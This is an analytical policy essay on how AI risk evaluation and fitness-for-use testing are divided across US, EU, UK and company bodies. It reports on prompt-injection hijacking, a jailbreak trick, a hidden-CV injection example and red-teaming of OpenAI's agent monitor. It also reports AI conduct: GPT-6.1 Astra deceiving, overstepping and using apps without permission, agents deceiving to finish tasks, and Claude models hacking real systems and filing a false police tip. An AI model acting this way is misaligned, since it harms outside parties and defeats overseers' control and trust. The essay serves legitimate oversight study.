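| Cost | One American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them |
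| Harmful requests | With a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8% |
| Censorship | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Reporting these results together helped because some of them bear on both risk and fitness for use. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' passwords, which makes them dangerous to other people and also bad office assistants. A buyer who saw only a performance report might have chosen such an agent for routine work. The cost result was also useful because DeepSeek's models had a reputation for being cheap, and a low price per word can be misleading if a model needs more words or more attempts to finish a task.

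Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political. He stressed that the testers had found no spyware or hidden back door, and that people who run a downloaded model on their own computers do not send their data to China. This does not refute the report's results, since the report did not claim to have found spyware, but it is a fair warning to readers who took "security" to mean that DeepSeek was stealing data.

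The choice of subject is harder to defend. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the American models were included only for comparison. An agency that wanted to know the American models' weaknesses would have learned much less from the results.

Splitting the report between two bodies would not have solved this problem, because a security tester and a performance tester who both answered to the Commerce Secretary would have faced the same pressure to make American products look good. But combining the topics did create a difficulty. Deciding which political statements are misleading takes more judgment than counting solved programming tasks, and a reader who distrusts the political results may also discount the programming results.

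The performance half of the evaluation also covered less than a fitness-for-use test would. Benchmarks can compare models' ability to write software, but nobody observed civil servants using DeepSeek over a month. The evaluation shows that one small team can measure danger and performance together, but not that the team can test a product properly for every kind of user.

### CAISSI and federal purchasing

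An agency choosing between models could have used the DeepSeek report, but the budget office's rules would still have required it to do its own testing. Those rules do not require agencies to get CAISI's approval before buying a model, so the centre's role in purchasing is advisory.

Some of that advice concerns how to read test scores. In February 2026 the centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a statistical guide for evaluators, developers and buyers, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. The guide distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from the accuracy it would have on the much larger population of similar questions (generalized accuracy).

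Suppose a model answers the same 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly every time, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample of the work an agency needs done, the standard error of the model's generalized accuracy is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 86%. A rival that scores 83% may be no better at the agency's work.

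The laboratory and the centre tried their methods on results from 22 AI models. They found that a more elaborate statistical model, which also estimates each question's difficulty, often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. The same methods would work equally well for a test of dangerous knowledge, so separate testers of risk and fitness could share them without working in the same facility or under the same management.

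### Who should check the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, argues that nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the authority to catch mistakes. If the standard were too high, or the tests revealed too little of a model's ability, a dangerous model could pass as ordinary and the public would never know.

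Combining these roles is not unusual. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both sets American car safety standards and crash-tests cars. But it publishes its crash data, so engineers and rival manufacturers can challenge a bad test. The NSA's tests are secret, so the Federation's point about errors is stronger than its point about concentrated authority.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the companies whose models they assess. The NSA and other agencies would keep the final decision. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks the existing contracts make this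 manageable. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

Such assessors would be well protected from AI companies but poorly protected from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. A department can cut off such help quickly, as happened to the operational test office in 2025. An assessor would need a multi-year contract and the right to tell Congress when it disagreed with the NSA, in a classified report if necessary.

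### A clearinghouse for auditors

The other proposal from the Federation of American Scientists addresses the problem of companies choosing their own evaluators. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with its next contract.

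On 29 September the White House released an accord in which leading developers pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. An auditing firm could help design a developer's safeguards, agree to examine only the easy parts, and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. A clearinghouse could close it by setting the scope of each audit as well as choosing the auditor.

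Critics have attacked some existing evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into reducing AI risks (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). To accredit auditors, the clearinghouse would have to decide whether shared beliefs should disqualify them, as well as financial ties. Excluding everyone with strong views on AI risk might rule out many of the people with the most experience of testing for it.

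Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration that could pressure CAISSI could probably pressure the officials who assign the auditors. None of the four main recommendations separates risk auditors from those who test fitness for use. The clearinghouse could still match each audit to suitable specialists, such as biologists for one model and hospital staff for another.

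The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop paying and choose its own again, unless Congress or customers required the clearinghouse's approval.

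## How the European Union and Britain divide the two tasks

In the AI Act, in force since August 2024, EU legislators deliberately set separate rules for large models that can do many kinds of work and for AI systems with a particular task, such as ranking job applicants. Britain has no such law. A government institute there studies the dangers of advanced models, while existing regulators judge the products in their own fields.

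### The EU's rules for models

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU through a model's advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

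Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these companies must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since August 2025. The companies test the models themselves and do not need approval to release them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model if it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company has complied. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

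The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company does not learn the test questions. Britain's institute had no such power when it examined GPT-6 Astra, and it worked without many of the reasoning summaries.

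Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission therefore faces a difficult choice between independence and experience, because many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models gained it working for the developers.

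The Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales.

The Commission has little experience of using these powers. In October 2026 it was looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had hacked other firms (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), and some argue that a research exemption protects the companies. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin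 that month. It is too early to tell whether a company would hand over its weights on demand or fight the order in court.

### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that do not follow it must satisfy the Commission another way. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

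The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside test only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

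Signatories also promise to give outside researchers free access to their models after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and publish what they find. Each signatory's report to the AI Office must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why none took part.

That last requirement is useful because it gives a regulator evidence that the company did not write. But the company still chooses its evaluators. It also makes the first judgment that a new model is as safe as an old one, a claim an outsider might want to check.

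### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The other set of rules covers "high-risk" AI systems. Cooley, a law firm, lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as toys and medical devices also counts as high-risk.

The company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and robust enough for its intended purpose. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to fitness-for-use testing, though its aim is to protect health, safety and people's rights. A hiring tool could meet every requirement and still pick worse employees than an experienced recruiter.

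For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the maker to assess its own system through a procedure called internal control, with no outside certifying body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps, none of which is a new test: the maker verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match those documents. A certifying body is involved only for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own laws already require one.

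The Act allows something like an operational test. Makers may try a high-risk system with a customer under real-world conditions before selling it, but they don't have to. The United States, by contrast, requires a field test for its major weapons.

After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it and demand its documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission.

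| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the assessment | Large-scale harm from the model's capabilities | Safety, rights and accuracy in the intended use |
| First assessor | The model's maker, with outside evaluators under the code | The system's maker, or a certifying body in some cases |
| Supervisor | The AI Office | Usually a national authority |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products |

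The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply to listed uses in August 2026 and to products a year later. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on dangerous models at least 16 months before its rules on whether a hiring tool is fit for purpose.

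If a company sells the first copy of a tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that version after that date without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company with a finished product therefore has a reason to release it early and avoid significant design changes. Older tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

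### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a small company sells a tool that reads job applications, questions candidates by text and ranks them. The tool runs on another company's large model, and both sets of rules are in force.

The model's maker tests whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the AI Office may check that work. The hiring company tests whether its tool ranks applicants accurately and without bias, and whether a recruiter can overrule the rankings. If a rejected applicant complains, a national authority may investigate the tool.

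The hiring company first learns about the model from its documentation, which under the European Commission's *Article 53* must give the company a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The minimum contents in *Annex XII*, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, include the model's intended tasks, the rules for its use and how it interacts with other software. The maker puts the detailed account of how it evaluated the model, with results, in a separate file for the authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the hiring company may never see that account.

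The July 2026 amendments should help. The two companies will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the hiring company needs to comply, and regulators can fine them if they don't. But when an employer adapts a ready-made chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot's maker doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

A national authority that can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model may ask the AI Office for help, but only after trying to get the information itself. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires the Office to reply within 30 days with whatever it considers relevant. An authority that doesn't know what the Office has found may not know to ask.

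Now suppose the hiring company connects the model to its customers' email and personnel files so that it can arrange interviews. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the model to send over the other candidates' records. Testing the model alone would not reveal this danger, because the model alone has no records to send, and neither would testing how fairly the tool ranks people.

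Both companies have related duties. The model's maker should test the model with tools attached, but it cannot try every customer's combination. The hiring company must make its system resist attacks, but it assesses its own compliance, and a national authority may not look at the file until something has gone wrong. The AI Office has no routine reason to examine another company's hiring tool. A formal duty does not guarantee that anyone will run the test, since the V-22's developmental testers were also formally responsible for the hazard they left unexplored.

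If the model's maker sells the hiring tool itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool, though national authorities still supervise some fields, such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. The EU will therefore have one supervisor for some hiring tools and two for others that do the same job. In a few years, regulators could compare how many hazards each arrangement missed. The Defense Science Board lacked this kind of evidence when it advised against merging the Pentagon's test offices. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that make their own large models are also richer and have more testers.

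The amendments also include a small version of the auditing clearinghouse proposed in the United States. When a system under the AI Office needs outside certification, the Commission assigns the work to a certifying body and the maker pays. Makers of other biometric systems that need outside certification can usually choose the certifying body themselves. The Commission will assign certifiers for few systems, because most listed uses need no outside certification and the Office does not supervise AI in regulated products.

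### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a budget of about £66 million a year. Its researchers study whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, how well safeguards withstand attack, and whether people could lose control of a model.

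Companies give the institute access to their models by agreement, often before release. It is not a regulator and cannot approve, delay or block a model. In a 2024 account of its methods, it described its evaluations as a secondary check and said it does not try to declare any system safe.

Voluntary access has still led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. A company has good reason to welcome free help of this kind, but if a finding would delay a profitable release, the company could respond by giving the institute less time or access for the next model.

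In May 2024 the institute also released Inspect, free software that other testers can use to run evaluations. A tester provides a set of tasks, a way for the model to work on them (such as running code) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a detailed log. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had moved its work from its own software to Inspect by early 2026.

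Inspect is shared software that suits either kind of test, because it can score both hacking attempts and medical advice. An error in it could distort many bodies' results at once, as an error in the F-35 simulator could have. But anyone can read and correct Inspect's code, which no contractor's licence restricts. Each tester can also keep its own questions secret.

### Britain's product regulators

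Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, judges products by their intended purpose. Software for diagnosing or treating patients usually counts as a medical device. Manufacturers can certify low-risk devices themselves, while an approved body first examines the evidence for other devices. The agency can order an unsafe device off the market, a power that the AI Security Institute does not have over models.

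A general chatbot probably becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for diagnosis, but people asking it about their symptoms does not make it one. Whether the agency looks at a product therefore depends on what the company says it is for, and hospital staff may use a general assistant in ways no medical regulator has examined.

No single British regulator approves hiring tools, though data protection and equality law both apply to them. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI for recruitment. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. It checked how the tools used personal data, not whether they chose good employees. But it examined products that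 recruiters could already buy, while no hiring company has yet had to complete the EU's assessment.

### Independence and the use of evidence

The EU's AI Office and Britain's institute both get their money from government, not from the companies they examine. Both are also part of organisations that want AI to spread. The AI Office may run a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised programme that helps companies bring AI systems to market, and the British institute's parent department is responsible for growing the country's AI industry. The medicines regulator has stronger powers but collects fees from the companies it regulates.

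The EU promised the AI Office "adequate resources" in its July 2026 amendments but named no figure. The Pentagon's operational test office was left open to cuts by the same weakness. The British institute has even less protection, since no statute established it and ministers could close it or change its remit.

The AI Office can move more directly from evidence to a binding decision, because the Commission can act on its own evaluation, while the British institute has to persuade a company or a minister. But the institute often sees a model while engineers can still change it, and the AI Office has no general right to test every model before release. On present evidence the institute has done more to find and fix faults, although the AI Office has had its powers for only four months.

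People who judge products built on a model also need the evidence about that model. The EU has at least written a procedure for sharing it, with a deadline. No British law requires the institute to tell the medicines regulator what it has learned about a model used in a medical product. A British hospital considering an assistant built on Astra might have to learn what the institute found from OpenAI's own document.

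## Evaluation inside and around the AI companies

AI developers still do most of the testing of their own models. They can examine a model's internals and change it between tests, and neither the United States nor Britain requires anyone else to approve a release. Most of what anyone learns about a model therefore depends on how its developer divides the testing among its staff.

### Who tests a model, and who can stop it

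Companies tend to have specialist teams study dangers. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which attacks models to find what harm they could do, and an alignment team, which studies whether models behave as people intend. OpenAI has a head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and other staff who work on monitoring and security.

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 described an arrangement closer to the military one. The model's developers run tests throughout training. At major milestones, a group outside the development team runs its own tests on data the developers do not see and gives them only general findings. Although this group is separate from the developers, it checks for both dangerous capabilities and ordinary breaches of Google's content rules.

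Outsiders have a harder time telling who decides that a model works well enough to sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages. It includes the review that a model goes through before Anthropic's staff start using it, but it does not cover usefulness to customers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does include clinical scores beside cyberattack results, but publishing them together does not show whether the same people weighed both.

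People near the top of each company have the power to delay a release. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could hold back a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At Anthropic, the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, can each veto a big advance in capability, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But in the same policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

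These people may stop a model, but little requires them to do so or to tell the public what they decided. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by contrast, must report to Congress.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. It had planned to release the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also used apps without permission, according to Gangwar's summary of the reports (2026, *OpenAI cancels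 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, because people can lose control of it, and it is also a bad product. An office that asks an assistant to draft an email does not want it to send the email and then deny sending it. One finding about GPT-6.1 Astra therefore answered the questions of both harm and fitness for use.

But a separate fitness tester might easily have missed it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a meeting room, but the agent has no access to the calendar. It finds a colleague's password in a shared file and uses it to book the room. A test that counts finished tasks would score this as a success, and a model that did it often would look better than one that stopped to ask. In its *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped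 their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it.

Two separate bodies might have caught the problem sooner, because there would have been two chances to notice it. If each had a 60% chance of noticing, and their misses were unrelated, at least one would notice 84% of the time. But their misses would probably be related, since both would likely rely on the same logs and on similar simulated tasks. OpenAI caught the fault before release, so earlier detection would mainly have shortened the time the model spent in use or testing inside the company. That would still have been useful, and Jain stressed that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

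Two bodies might also have argued about whose problem it was. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a narrow miss. If each team had set its own bar, a risk team might have found the deception just tolerable, while a product team might have treated the overstepping as an annoyance to fix in the next version. Each team could then have passed a model that neither would have passed after seeing all the evidence. Or each could have assumed that the other was handling the problem, as the V-22's testers did.

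On balance, this case suggests that both kinds of tester should read the same logs and that either should be able to hold up the release. It is weak evidence for or against putting them in separate organisations. The public does not know when OpenAI's staff first saw the behaviour, or how many earlier models came close to the limit and were released anyway. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after a newspaper had reported it, and a company that quietly drops a model has no obvious reason to publish the results.

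### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outside evaluators could fill some of that gap. METR has had more access to the leading companies than most, and its work in 2026 also shows what an evaluator gives up for that access.

From 21 July to 11 August, one employee each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They found several new vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

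Their full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Keeping the details there makes sense because a precise list of weaknesses would help a person or model exploit them. The exercise also covered only the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it.

METR had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of that report, so the reviewers could check Anthropic's argument but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

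The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A later assessment had much more access but made much less of its evidence public. From August to October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with its researchers. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration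 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

The missing evidence matters because the estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that some of METR's staff would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low,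 but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The terms have varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Best internal models, with their full reasoning, and private information | Companies could redact their own information or drop out without notice |
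| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Code, settings and interviews | Full report stayed internal |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, published in October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Scores for unreleased models, training figures and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR acknowledged with unusual frankness, in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. A careful evaluator might have cut such claims anyway, but METR said the relationship played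 a part, and a reader cannot know what the report would have contained without it.

Money is less of a problem for METR than access. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what the US government's testing centre receives in a year. METR has enough money to risk annoying a company, but it can study that company's unreleased models afterwards only if the company lets it back in.

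Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The reviews of October and November are some evidence that METR is not too lenient, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and thought it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold, but they do not show that METR has any authority independent of Anthropic.

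In October Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices, with company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, though a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. Government support might eventually give them firmer protection.

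Nearly all of this outside work concerns danger. SecureBio, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names as an evaluator, studies biological risks. No comparable team works inside a developer to test whether its models help nurses or accountants. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said at a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Her point applies to both risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing.

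### Tests that reached real people

More realistic tests can also do real harm. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

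Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the system was misconfigured and the connection was live.

Finding the cases was difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three of them. Preparing material for METR's coming visit led Anthropic to discover in August, before METR had read any of it, that the search had missed a set of records, one of which contained the fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by Claude, and found nothing else as serious.

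On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

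There has been some disagreement about whether to blame the model or the test. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real computers, but it does not settle whether a better-behaved model would have noticed and stopped, which an alignment tester would want to know. A fault in test equipment can therefore hide a fault in the model, particularly if one team owns the equipment and another studies behaviour.

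Separate organisations would not have prevented these accidents. A government institute ran one set of tests and a private partner built another, and both reached outsiders. The tests lacked containment, meaning barriers that hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Testers can block the internet connection rather than just tell the model it has none, try to break out themselves first, watch the run as it happens, and decide beforehand what would make them stop it. Armies similarly clear a firing range before a live-fire test. The Marines who flew as passengers in the V-22's operational tests had no such protection.

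Containment makes tests somewhat less realistic. A model cut off from the internet may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would outside. Copies of real websites are expensive to build and never complete, and a test of a shopping or research assistant is much less useful without live pages. It makes sense to start with a sealed copy and open connections one at a time, only to systems whose owners have agreed. This is slower and would still miss some faults that appear only on the open web, but it avoids involving website operators who never agreed to take part.

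### The Illinois audits

Every outside evaluation described so far depended on a company's consent. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will change this for large developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires them to undergo annual independent audits beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first U.S. state law to require such audits.

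How much the audits achieve will depend first on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent". Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but would have trouble doing its work without the companies' models. The accountant's standard that Gyges has in mind would probably exclude some of METR's staff. A large accounting firm could more easily show that it had no such ties, but might struggle to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming.

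Since the duty falls on the developer, it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, unless the state adds something like the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. METR's reviews avoid that financial dependence because donors pay for them.

The law resembles those of New York and California, which make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under a law of this kind, an auditor would most naturally check whether the company wrote the required framework and followed it. That check is useful because outsiders can't easily do it now, but it is much narrower than asking whether a model is dangerous. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly, or rewrite a strict one before the audit. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change its main safety policy at any time. Calvin complains that a second, weaker Anthropic document, its "frontier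 compliance framework", has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. If auditors checked only that document, they could pass the company without looking at most of what METR examined in October.

A yearly audit also suits a company's procedures better than its individual models. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. A yearly auditor could ask who made each of those decisions, what evidence they had and whether anyone overruled a tester. METR similarly argues for regular assessments of whole companies, because models can do harm inside a company before they are released. A hospital would still have to test for itself whether the model helps its doctors.

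## What carries over from weapons to AI

Applying the military record to AI requires deciding which AI tester corresponds to which military one. Two pairings are reasonable, and they lead to opposite conclusions about which AI tester most needs independence.

### Two ways to match the tests

If we match the tests by stage, risk evaluation corresponds to developmental testing. Risk evaluators usually examine a model before its release, with help from the engineers who built it and without ordinary users, and developmental testers work under much the same conditions. Fitness-for-use testing corresponds to operational testing, because a hospital can find out whether a model helps its nurses only by letting nurses use it.

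We can also match the two fields' tests by which one threatens a programme when the results are bad. For a weapon, it is operational testing, as with the Sergeant York gun. For an AI model, it is more often risk evaluation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, whereas a mediocre score on clinicians' questions would probably have lost the company only some customers. On this view, risk evaluation corresponds to operational testing.

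Congress gave operational testing a director with a legal right to report, but left developmental testing with the officials who develop and buy weapons. If a government copied this arrangement for AI and matched the tests by the stage at which they occur, it would protect the people who test AI in hospitals and leave risk evaluators inside the companies. If it matched them by threat instead, it would protect the risk evaluators but not the people who test AI in hospitals.

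The threat to testers' findings is a better guide than the stage of testing to how independent AI risk evaluators should be. Congress protected operational testers because programme managers had reasons to soften or hide their results, and those reasons would have been the same if field tests came first. AI developers have a similar motive when a finding could delay a release. The stage of testing is more useful for deciding what evaluators should see. Like developmental testers, they need early versions, internal records and engineers who will answer questions.

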